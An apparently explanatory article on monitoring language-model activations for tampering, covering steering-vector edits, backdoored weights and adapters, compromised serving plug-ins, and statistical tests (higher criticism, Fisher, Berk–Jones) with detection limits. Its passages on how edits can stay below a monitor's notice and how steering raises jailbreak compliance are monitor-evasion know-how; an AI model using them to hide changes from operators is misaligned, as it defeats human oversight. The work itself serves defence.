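# Detecting tampering with a model's activations by combining many weak signals

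## What is tampering with a model's activations, and why can its traces be faint?

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, the last of which produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Tampering with activations means any change to them that the model's operator did not intend. An intruder may alter the software that runs the model, a downloaded component may have effects that its description omits, or someone may have planted behaviour in the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training).

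Tampering with activations can change what a model does without making any single activation look unusual. A defender might still detect it by combining many weak traces, but whether this works depends partly on how the model handles its activations and partly on statistics.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

For each token, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The standard description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early Anthropic study of toy models with at most two layers. No layer overwrites the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added.

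A defender can collect many measurements from even a small model. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model by current standards, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*). Recording the residual stream vector after every layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

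A change at one point also tends to leave traces elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer writes to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A change at layer 10 can therefore still be visible at layer 30. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can also carry the change to later tokens. Traces can fade, though, because some components seem to clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

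The stream has no privileged basis, so if you rotated all 4,096 axes, along with the matrices that use them, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no general reason for a meaningful change to line up with one coordinate, and its direction will usually mix a great many of them.

### The basic edit

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Write h for the stream at some layer and token, v for the added direction and α for a multiplier. Then

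h becomes h + αv.

When v pushes the model towards some concept or behaviour, it is called a steering vector, and α is the injection strength. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) take v to be the average difference between activations on answers that show a trait and activations on answers that show its opposite. They try multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, so a strength of 1.5 means one and a half times that difference. If v were first scaled to length one, the same push would have quite a different number, so injection strengths mean little unless we know how v was scaled.

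Steering has many legitimate uses, and it is tampering only when the operator did not intend it. The distinction can blur because a vector that an operator adds on purpose may also have effects they did not intend. Li and colleagues applied vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, and found that these also changed how often six open models complied with harmful requests. When combined with simple jailbreak prompts, some vectors raised the compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by as much as 50.

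A little arithmetic shows how an edit can hide. Suppose that each of the 4,096 coordinates varies over ordinary text with a standard deviation of 1, and that αv has length 6.4 and spreads evenly over all of them. Since the square root of 4,096 is 64, each coordinate moves by 0.1, a tenth of its ordinary variation. Nobody watching one coordinate would notice. (Real coordinates differ in scale and move together, so actual figures will vary.)

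### Where the change enters

What a defender can do about an edit depends a good deal on how it got in.

**Serving software.** Operators usually run models through an inference engine, a program that groups requests from many users and runs them through the model together. vLLM is a major open-source example. Whoever controls the engine can edit activations without changing the weights on disk. vLLM itself does not let users change internal states, but plug-ins now do, for individual requests. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in with a passive mode that records internal states and an active mode that alters them. The steering vector, its strength and the layers it affects can all differ between requests. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that switches such functions on and off for individual requests without interrupting service.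 It also allows conditional edits, in which the result of a test at one layer determines whether later layers are edited. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, applies steering only to the request that specifies it, even when the engine batches that request with others. It runs on models of up to a trillion parameters.

Researchers made these tools for monitoring and study, and they help defenders read activations with little overhead. They also show that an edit could affect one request in thousands and leave the operator's test prompts unchanged. Slow responses might not reveal the edit either, since Blum and colleagues measured no overhead from functions that were installed but idle.

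The defender sees the model's text, its output probabilities, and its activations if the engine exports them, but those activations come through the software under suspicion. The suspicion is reasonable, since The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a vulnerability in a cache server that works with vLLM. But the operator has the original weights and can recompute the activations for the same input on a trusted machine.

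People also share small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, such as steering vectors. llama.cpp, a program for running open models, can load a downloaded steering vector with a single command-line option, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts vectors for several popular models. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that shared steering components can have hidden harmful effects.

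This defender is in a fairly strong position because they have the component as a file and can run the same text with and without it, then subtract the activations. But the component is meant to change activations, so a difference doesn't show whether it also does something beyond its description. Examining the file itself can help answer that. Li and colleagues compared each of their vectors with the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of their six models, the overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected compliance under one type of jailbreak prompt, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

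LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour, allow a similar inspection. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers without running the model. A simple classifier then used these numbers to separate poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both, and a defender has no labelled examples of an unfamiliar kind of poisoning.

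A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters or a topic. The serving software works correctly, so recomputing the activations from the same input and weights would reproduce the tampered values. The defender can examine the weights and read every activation, but does not know the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it.

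Defenders sometimes have something close to a clean copy of the suspect model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the base model, which the supplier trained further to make the suspect one, is often public. But harmless further training changes a model too. To see how much this matters, they trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. With these controls, two results that had looked like detections against the base model alone turned out not to be. Comparing a suspect model with its base can therefore reveal fine-tuning, but the defender still has to work out whether that fine-tuning included a backdoor.

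Other defenders have no base model to compare with. Min and colleagues designed a monitor (a detector outside the model that reads its activations or output probabilities) for that situation. It examines how the residual stream changes from layer to layer in the suspect model alone, and compares the pattern with the one from 200 clean examples. Of the five alternatives they tested it against, one runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect, and three modify the suspect's weights.

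### From one measurement to a hundred

Without an exact copy to compare with, a monitor has to test whether its measurements are unusual. Suppose it takes one measurement per request, such as the residual stream's position along a chosen direction. This number varies even without tampering, because the text varies. The null distribution describes this variation, and the monitor estimates it from a calibration set of clean examples.

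Suppose the null distribution is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tampering shifts the measurement up by half a standard deviation. A typical tampered request then measures 0.5. Its p-value, the probability that a request without tampering would measure at least that high, is 0.31. An alarm set at 0.5 would therefore go off for nearly a third of clean requests, which is too often to be useful.

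If the alarm threshold is set at 2.33, only 1% of clean requests exceed it. That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of untampered cases that raise an alarm. It is not a strict standard, since a service with a million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms. Even so, the test catches only about 3% of tampered requests, a share called its power, or detection rate. A related measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered case scores above a random clean one, and here it is 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

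Suppose next that the monitor averages 100 independent measurements of the same request, each shifted by the same half a standard deviation. The average also shifts by 0.5. The random variations in the measurements partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average falls by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, from 1 to 0.1. The shift is now five standard deviations, and the monitor catches more than 99% of tampered requests at the same false positive rate.

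| Measurements averaged | Shift, in standard deviations of the average | P-value of a typical tampered reading | Power at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 23% | 0.87 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 57% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 99.6% | 0.9998 |

Each measurement is equally uninformative in every row of the table. Even averaging, the simplest way to combine them, shows why 131,072 numbers per token might be enough to detect an edit that can't be detected from any one of them.

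The gain from combining measurements depends on assumptions that real activations may not satisfy. One is that the measurements vary independently, because their ups and downs cancel only if they are unrelated. If all 100 measurements rose and fell together, their average would be no better than any one of them. Consecutive layers of a residual stream are related because each layer's vector is the previous vector plus an addition, so 131,072 numbers amount to far fewer independent measurements.

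The calculation also assumes the null distribution is known. Averaging magnifies errors in that distribution just as it magnifies tampering. If the true clean mean of every measurement is 0.1 higher than the monitor's estimate, the error barely matters for one measurement. For the average of 100, it is one standard deviation, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 9%. Min and colleagues, with their 200 clean examples, aimed for a false positive rate of 10% in their backdoor tests and got between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model.

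Finally, the shift has to be present in every measurement. If only 10 of the 100 measurements contain the shift, the average moves by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and power drops back to 3%, the same as for a single measurement. This condition is easy to violate. For example, an edit at layer 20 leaves the first 19 layers unchanged for that token, so every measurement from those layers dilutes the average.

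## How can many unremarkable measurements add up to an alarm?

Averaging is only one way to combine measurements. The best choice depends on whether the signal is dense, meaning it affects many of the measurements, or sparse, meaning it affects few.

Suppose a monitor takes N = 10,000 independent measurements of one request, scaled so that without tampering each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tampering shifts 100 of them up by 2, and the monitor doesn't know which 100. A single reading above 2 is weak evidence of tampering, since about 225 of the unshifted measurements exceed 2 by chance, compared with about 50 of the shifted ones.

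### Adding everything, or taking the largest

The simplest rule adds the measurements, which is equivalent to averaging them. The shifts raise the sum by 100 × 2 = 200, or two standard deviations, since the sum's standard deviation is √10,000 = 100. For a 5% false positive rate, the alarm sounds when the sum is more than 1.64 standard deviations above its normal mean, and the monitor catches this tampering 64% of the time.

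A chi-square test adds the squares instead. Without tampering, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 141. Each shifted measurement adds 2² = 4 on average, so the total rises by 400, or 2.8 standard deviations, and power rises to 87%. Squaring helps because it gives large readings more weight. It also removes the sign, so the total would still rise by 400 if half the shifts went up and half went down, which would cancel out in the plain sum.

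Fisher's method converts each measurement to a p-value, p, and sums −2 log p over all the measurements. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total, and a p-value of 0.001 adds 13.8. Without tampering, the total averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 200. The 100 shifted measurements raise the total by about 644, or 3.2 standard deviations, so the test detects the tampering 94% of the time.

The opposite approach is to use only the largest measurement. Any of the 10,000 measurements could be high by chance, so the cutoff has to be strict. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% by 10,000, so the smallest p-value must fall below 0.000005, which corresponds to a measurement above 4.42. A shifted measurement gets that high only 0.8% of the time. With 100 shifted measurements, plus the occasional fluke among the rest, the test raises an alarm 57% of the time.

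This ranking holds only for this signal. Here is the power of each rule, still at a 5% false positive rate, alongside a much denser signal and a much sparser one:

| Rule | All 10,000 shifted by 0.03 | 100 shifted by 2 | 10 shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 91% | 64% | 11% |
| Chi-square | 6% | 87% | 30% |
| Fisher | 86% | 94% | 25% |
| Largest value | 6% | 57% | 98% |

The sum works well when many measurements shift in a known direction. Chi-square works well for moderately large shifts whose direction is unknown, and the largest value works well for a few strong shifts. Fisher's method works in many of these cases but does poorly when only ten measurements shift.

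Fisher's method also has a theoretical weakness. Donoho and Jin (2004) proved in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that it stops working as N grows if the number of shifted measurements grows more slowly than √N and the shifts are no larger than √(2 log N), roughly the size of the largest fluke. Here √N is 100, so the main example is right at the boundary.

A defender who doesn't know how an edit will spread would like a test that copes with all the sparse cases.

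### Tukey's 11 significant results

In his 1976 class notes at Princeton, the statistician John Tukey told a story that leads to such a test. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 of them significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5, which is 5% of 250.

Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results. If there are no real effects, this number has mean 250 × 0.05 = 12.5 and standard deviation √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.4, so the psychologist's score is (11 − 12.5)/3.4 = −0.43. Tukey suggested treating the tests as collectively significant if the score is 2 or more, which here would have required 20 significant results. He called this second-level test higher criticism.

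For N measurements and any cutoff t on the p-values, the same score is

score(t) = (number of p-values at or below t − N × t) / √(N × t × (1 − t)).

The numerator is the observed count minus the count expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the observed count when there is no tampering. Without tampering, the score at any one cutoff roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, provided the expected count isn't tiny.

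Tukey's 5% is only one possible cutoff, and in the main example it isn't a very good one:

| Count measurements above | Expected without tampering | Expected with tampering | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 (Tukey's 5%) | 500 | 559 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 227.5 | 275 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 92 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 29.2 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

About 29 measurements exceed 3, compared with the 13.5 expected by chance. None of the 29 is remarkable alone, and the monitor can't identify which of them were tampered with, but the count is more than four standard deviations above what chance would produce.

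The best cutoff lies far above 2, the centre of the shifted measurements, because unshifted measurements become rare much faster than shifted ones at higher values. Donoho and Jin showed that for weak signals in very large samples, the most informative cutoff is twice the shift.

The monitor doesn't know the shift, so it can't choose the cutoff in advance. Donoho and Jin's solution was to try every cutoff and keep the highest score. In practice this means sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and writing p(i) for the i-th smallest. Exactly i of the N p-values are at or below p(i), so the score there is

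HC(i) = √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i) × (1 − p(i))).

Here i/N is the share of p-values at or below p(i), and p(i) is the share expected there by chance. The √N in front and the square root in the denominator convert the difference into standard deviations. This is the earlier score with its numerator and denominator divided by N. The higher criticism statistic, HC\*, is the largest HC(i), usually taken over i from 1 to N/2. Cutoffs between two p-values don't need checking, because raising the cutoff without including another p-value only lowers the score.

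*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) uses the formula above to detect a signal, but uses a second version to choose features for a classifier. The second version replaces the denominator with √((i/N) × (1 − i/N)), which uses the observed share instead of the expected one. At a cutoff of 3, the main example scores 4.3 with the first denominator and 2.9 with the second, so a critical value calculated for one version is wrong for the other.

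### How high a score should raise the alarm?

Searching thousands of cutoffs makes a high score by chance more likely, so Tukey's threshold of 2 is too low. Large-sample theory gives a threshold of about √(2 log log N), which is 2.1 for 10,000 measurements. That is also far too low in practice, and simulation gives better values. Donoho and Jin ran 100,000 simulations for each of several sample sizes and found that the 5% critical value of HC\* was about 4.7 for both 5,000 and 25,000 measurements.

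That is more than the 4.4 expected in our example at its best cutoff. The smallest p-values cause the trouble. Among 10,000 clean p-values the smallest should be around 1 in 10,000, but by luck it is sometimes a hundred times smaller, and HC(1) then jumps to about 10. The chance that HC(1) alone exceeds a large value x is about 1/x², which falls slowly as x grows. At a 1% false positive rate the critical value of HC\* is about 10, and at 0.1% it is over 30.

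Donoho and Jin therefore recommend HC+, which leaves out p-values below 1/N. Its critical values are about 3.2 at a 5% false positive rate, 4.0 at 1% and 5.0 at 0.1%, and they hardly change between 1,000 and 125,000 measurements. The realistic critical value for the main example is 3.2. Reaching it at the cutoff of 3 requires at least 26 measurements above 3, which happens about 76% of the time. Searching other cutoffs as well can only raise that probability.

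Higher criticism is not always the best test. In this example, Fisher's method catches 94% of cases, which is hard to beat. But when ten measurements shift by 4, the expected excess peaks at about 6 standard deviations, well above the critical value, while Fisher's method catches only a quarter of cases. When all 10,000 shift by 0.03, the excess peaks at 2.4 and the plain sum is the better test. Higher criticism suits signals that are sparse and individually weak, when the defender doesn't know how sparse or how weak they are.

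The Berk–Jones test searches the same sorted p-values but scores each cutoff differently. It multiplies N by

(i/N) × log((i/N)/p(i)) + (1 − i/N) × log((1 − i/N)/(1 − p(i))),

counting only cutoffs where i/N is larger than p(i), and takes the maximum. This formula measures how poorly a coin with success probability p(i) explains i successes in N tosses. When i/N and p(i) are close, the result is about half the square of HC(i), so the two tests nearly agree.

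Higher criticism (HC) and Berk–Jones differ in the extreme tail, where counts are too small to be approximately normal, such as 2.6 against an expected 0.3. In the main example, the Berk–Jones score, converted to HC's scale, is 3.7 at a cutoff of 3 and 2.5 at a cutoff of 4, where HC gives 4.0. A single extremely small p-value also distorts Berk–Jones less, because it enters the score through a logarithm. Berk–Jones suits the same sparse, weak signals as HC, and Donoho and Jin found that in large samples it has the same detection boundary, the limit on how rare and weak a signal can be before no test can find it. Subset scanning, which searches activations for the group with the most surprising p-values, can use either score.

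### Trying the tests on language-model text

The best evidence on how these tests perform with language models comes from watermark detection. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. In the Gumbel-max scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every possible next token, and the generator favours tokens with high numbers. Anyone with the key can later recompute the number for each token in a text. One minus that number is a p-value, so a text of 400 tokens gives 400 p-values. If people edit the text, the tokens they change no longer carry the signal, so the signal becomes sparser.

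In an early test, *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) compared rules that add up token scores, including Fisher's method, with a new family of tests that includes HC+ and a trimmed Berk–Jones test. OPT-1.3B, a small model even in 2024, generated 400-token continuations of 1,000 news-like documents. At a 1% false positive rate and a temperature of 0.1, the sum rules missed about 60% of watermarked texts and the best test in the new family missed about 30%. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. When it is low, the model nearly always picks the most likely token regardless of the watermark key, so the watermark is weak. At a temperature of 0.7, the signal was so strong that nearly every method needed only about 50 tokens to reduce its miss rate to 1%.

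Low temperature was also where the members of the family differed. The Berk–Jones-type test and one halfway between it and higher criticism beat every sum rule there, but higher criticism did not.

He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, ran a broader comparison, with eight tests, three watermarks and three open models of up to 13 billion parameters. For each watermark they set the tests against whichever sum rule did best, which is generous to the sum rules. The table gives the share of watermarked texts missed at a temperature of 0.3, with a target false positive rate of 1%, averaged over the three models:

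| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum rule | Higher criticism type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1% | 5.7% |
| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7% | 51.0% |
| Inverse transform | 400 | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| SynthID (Google) | 200 | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| SynthID (Google) | 400 | 44.4% | 25.0% |

Higher criticism did worse in every comparison at 200 tokens but better in every one at 400. A cruder test, which sorts the p-values into bins and compares the counts with what chance predicts, did better still at 400 tokens, missing only 2.9% of Gumbel-max texts. But some of these gains come from repetition. At low temperatures models repeat phrases, and each repeat produces the same numbers again, which distorts the distribution in a way these tests detect. When He and colleagues removed the repeated numbers, the tests lost some of their advantage and performed about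 as well as the sum rules.

The plain sum beat HC+ in all four settings of another early study, *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024). The study watermarked answers from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to 200 questions from each of two datasets. Each answer had 300 to 370 usable tokens, and the false positive rate was 1%. In the setting with the widest gap, the sum detected 97.5% of answers and HC+ detected 92%. After edits to the text, those rates fell to 87% and 71%.

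Their simulations suggest why. The sum tended to perform better with up to about 1,000 measurements, because even HC+ has a lopsided null distribution that raises its critical value. With more measurements and a weak enough signal, the sum's power levelled off at around 30%, while higher criticism's power kept rising towards 100%. A monitor that reads activations has far more than 1,000 numbers per request, which favours higher criticism, although many of those numbers are closely related.

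How the signal is spread across the measurements matters as well as how many there are. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) analysed a watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026, according to the reference list of *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on another watermark. The detector proposed for textGrain is Fisher's method. They proved that with the watermark's default configuration, Fisher's method succeeds in large samples essentially whenever any test can, because the watermark moves the whole distribution of scores and not just the tail. With other settings, the signal can gather in a small upper tail, where Fisher's method can fail completely on texts that another test would catch. They propose a test that counts small p-values at several scales, much as higher criticism does, and prove that it works in both situations.

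The designer of a watermark chooses the null distribution, which gives all of these detectors an advantage over a monitor of activations. Someone who writes without the key can't steer the numbers, so for human text they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are very nearly independent, whatever the text says. A quick simulation therefore gives the detector's critical value without any clean examples. Li, Ruan and colleagues tested this on 5,000 unwatermarked texts and got false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, against a target of 1%.

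Activations come with no such guarantee, and higher criticism relies on the tail of the null distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose the clean measurements in the main example had a standard deviation of 1.1, but the monitor was set up to use 1. About 32 of them would then exceed 3 without any tampering, which is more than the 29 that tampering produces when the standard deviation is 1.

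Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to 3,571 gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. Under the textbook null distribution, the chance of a score that high was about 1 in 20,000, but when they estimated the null distribution by shuffling the data, it was about 1 in 100.

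## How rare and weak can a signal be before no test can find it?

Some signals are so rare and weak that no test can detect them, however it combines the measurements. For a simple model of tampering, statisticians know where this limit lies. Yuri Ingster proved the result in the 1990s, and Jiashun Jin later did so independently. Donoho and Jin then showed that a test called higher criticism can detect signals down to this limit.

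### The model

A monitor takes n independent measurements. Without tampering, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tampering raises a fraction n^(−β) of them by √(2r log n) each, where log is the natural logarithm. The signal gets rarer as β increases and stronger as r increases.

Llama-3-8B produces n = 131,072 residual stream values for one token. Tampering affects n^(1−β) of them, which is about 111 if β is 0.6 and about three if β is 0.9. Each affected value shifts by √r times √(2 log n). Here √(2 log n) is 4.85, roughly the largest value expected by chance, so r = 0.25 means a shift of about 2.4.

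In this model, the fraction of measurements that carry the signal shrinks as n grows, while the shift grows very slowly to compensate. If both stayed fixed, any signal would become easy to detect with enough measurements, and there would be no limit to find.

### The detection boundary

The limit is a curve, called the detection boundary, which gives the smallest detectable r for each β:

- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
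- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If r is above the curve, the clean and tampered cases "separate", which means that some test has a false positive rate and a miss rate that both fall to zero as n grows. If r is below the curve, the cases "merge", and the two error rates of every test add up to at least 1 in the limit. A monitor can get a total of 1 without looking at the data. For example, if it raises an alarm at random on 5% of requests, it has a 5% false positive rate and misses 95% of tampering.

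A real monitor wouldn't know β and r, but if they were known, the best possible test would be the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without tampering. Even this test fails below the boundary, so every other test does too. Above the boundary, the likelihood ratio test still requires knowing how rare the signal is, whereas higher criticism succeeds without β or r, as Kotekal (2021) points out in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*.

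The boundary doesn't depend on every detail of the model. Donoho and Jin found the same boundary for measurements of signal power at different frequencies, which follow an exponential distribution instead of a normal one. For a different task, choosing features for a classifier, *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) derives a more general boundary that reduces to this one when the number of classes is fixed.

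### Where the curve comes from

We can recover the curve by counting how many measurements exceed a cutoff, as higher criticism does. Write the cutoff as √(2q log n), so that q plays the same role for the cutoff as r does for the shift. Ignoring factors that grow only as powers of log n:

1. About n^(1−q) clean measurements exceed the cutoff by chance. This count varies by about its square root, n^((1−q)/2).
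2. There are n^(1−β) affected measurements, and each exceeds the cutoff with probability n^(−(√q−√r)²), provided the cutoff is above the shift. Multiplying the two gives the number of extra exceedances.
3. Dividing the extra exceedances by the chance variation gives a score of n to the power (1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

If that exponent is positive for some q, the score grows without limit and the test succeeds. The exponent is largest when √q = 2√r, which puts the cutoff at twice the shift. Substituting this value gives an exponent of r − (β − 1/2), which is positive when r is greater than β − 1/2, so the first part of the boundary is r = β − 1/2.

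The best cutoff is twice the shift. To see why, call the shift μ and the cutoff z. Raising the cutoff loses some affected measurements but also reduces the noise from clean ones. In the tail of a normal distribution, the number of clean measurements above z falls at a proportional rate of about z. The noise is the square root of that number, so it falls at half the rate, z/2. The number of affected measurements above z falls at a rate of about z − μ. Raising the cutoff therefore helps while z/2 is greater than z − μ, which holds until z reaches 2μ.

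Setting the cutoff at twice the shift stops working when the shift is more than half the largest fluke, that is, when r exceeds 1/4. The cutoff would then be beyond √(2 log n), where almost no clean measurements are left to remove, so raising it past that point only loses affected ones. The best cutoff is therefore √(2 log n) itself, or q = 1, and the exponent becomes (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². It is positive when r is greater than (1 − √(1 − β))², which is the second part of the boundary. The two parts meet at β = 3/4 and r = 1/4.

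The evidence for very sparse signals is at the far end of the tail, so a test has to include the most extreme cutoffs. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, examined versions of higher criticism that search a restricted range of cutoffs. Leaving out the most extreme cutoffs severely reduced power for very sparse signals, while leaving out the mildest ones only slightly reduced it for moderately sparse signals.

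Counting shows that tampering can be detected above the curve, but not that a cleverer method would fail below it. To show that, *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The paper compares the distribution of one clean measurement with that of one measurement under tampering, when each measurement has only a small chance of being affected. If the squared distance shrinks faster than 1/n as n grows, n measurements together contain too little evidence for any test to detect the tampering.

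### When the largest value is enough

A test based on the largest measurement uses only values around √(2 log n) or higher. This corresponds to q = 1 in the derivation, so the test's boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β. For β above 3/4, this boundary is the best possible, and a simple Bonferroni test is as good in the limit as any more elaborate test. For β below 3/4, the test needs a stronger signal than the best possible test does, and the gap is widest at β = 1/2.

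With 131,072 measurements, the two boundaries are as follows:

| β | Affected measurements | Smallest detectable shift, best tests | Smallest detectable shift, largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 362 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 201 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 111 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Shifts are in standard deviations. The zero in the first row means that the necessary shift no longer has to grow like √(log n), as *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) explains. It doesn't mean that a test can detect every shift, however small.

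### Dense signals

When β is below 1/2, more than √n measurements are affected, and simply adding up all the measurements can detect the tampering. Shifting m of the n measurements by μ raises the sum by mμ/√n standard deviations. *Detecting Weak but Hierarchically-Structured Patterns in Networks* (Singh, Nowak and Calderbank, 2010) notes that any fixed shift, however small, therefore becomes detectable as n grows, as long as m grows faster than √n.

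If tampering shifts half of the 131,072 measurements by only 0.018 standard deviations in a known direction, a test on the sum of all the measurements catches 95% of cases at a 5% false positive rate.

That relies on knowing which way each measurement will move. Without this information, a monitor has to use the chi-square test, which needs a shift of about 0.16, nine times as large, for the same performance. No other test would do much better, because *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) proved that the chi-square test is essentially optimal for dense signals when the signs are unknown.

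*Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reviews earlier proofs that higher criticism also reaches the limit in the dense case. So in principle, a monitor could use it without knowing whether the signal is sparse or dense. But with a finite number of measurements, the plain sum can still work better, as it did when all 10,000 measurements shifted by 0.03.

### How far to trust the numbers for real activations

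The table's thresholds are too optimistic for Llama, because the boundary describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and n is only 131,072 here. Taken literally, they imply that a monitor could detect an edit to 111 of Llama's values if it shifted each by a little over 1.5 standard deviations, or an edit to three if it shifted each by a little over 3.3.

When tampering shifts 111 values by 1.5, the best cutoff is around 3. About 140 clean values exceed it by chance, give or take 12, and tampering adds about seven, which is too few for any monitor to detect reliably. At this point on the boundary, the false positive and miss rates of any test, even one designed using the true β and r, add up to at least 0.39.

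HC+ needs a shift of about 2.3 to catch half of such edits at a 5% false positive rate, and the largest-value test needs about 2.4. The advantage that theory predicts for higher criticism is barely visible here. When an edit affects three values, the largest-value test needs a shift of about 4.1 to catch half.

Adding measurements improves detection only slowly. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess for β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary. It was 1.6 standard deviations with a million measurements and 2.3 with ten billion. The second figure is still below the theoretical alarm threshold for ten billion measurements, which is 2.5 and is too low in practice.

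Donoho and Jin tested a signal well above the boundary by shifting 1,000 out of a million measurements by about 2, and the higher criticism scores with and without the signal were clearly separated. They also reported in their 2015 review that for reasonably large samples, the zone between "nearly impossible" and "rather satisfactory" detection is fairly narrow. The boundary is therefore useful for ruling out signals too rare and weak to detect and for comparing tests, but a monitor's designer should run simulations with the actual number of measurements before promising a detection rate.

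As with averaging, adding measurements that contain no signal makes detection harder, in this case because it raises β.

### When tampering also changes the variance

So far we have assumed that every affected measurement shifts by the same amount. In practice, an edit might affect some tokens more than others, or its strength might vary between requests. The affected measurements would then be both shifted and more spread out than clean ones.

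Cai and Wu describe the boundary for this case, which Cai, Jeng and Jin had worked out earlier. If the affected measurements have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the boundary is

- r = (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2), if σ² is below 2 and β is at most 1 − σ²/4
- r = (1 − σ√(1 − β))² otherwise, or zero if σ√(1 − β) is more than 1.

With σ = 1 this is the original curve. Here is what it implies for 131,072 measurements:

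| Standard deviation of affected measurements | Boundary shift, 111 affected | Boundary shift, 3 affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 |

Extra variance makes tampering easier to detect because it pushes more of the affected measurements into the tails. If the variance of the affected measurements is above 1/(1 − β), tampering can be detected without any shift in the mean. For β = 0.6, this means a standard deviation above about 1.6. Arias-Castro and colleagues found the same threshold separately, for signals that are as likely to be negative as positive. The monitor has to look for unusually low values as well as high ones, so it needs the two-sided version of higher criticism.

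The first row of the table is worse for a defender. An edit that makes the affected measurements vary less than usual has to shift them further before higher criticism can detect it, because fewer of them fall in the tail.

Shifts can also differ in size across coordinates, as they would with most steering vectors. Cai and Wu showed that if the shifts are √(2r log n) multiplied by a random factor with a fixed distribution, the boundary depends only on the largest value the factor can take. So for the same average shift, an uneven edit is easier to detect in the limit than an even one. With a finite number of measurements, detection also depends on how many of the shifts are close to the maximum.

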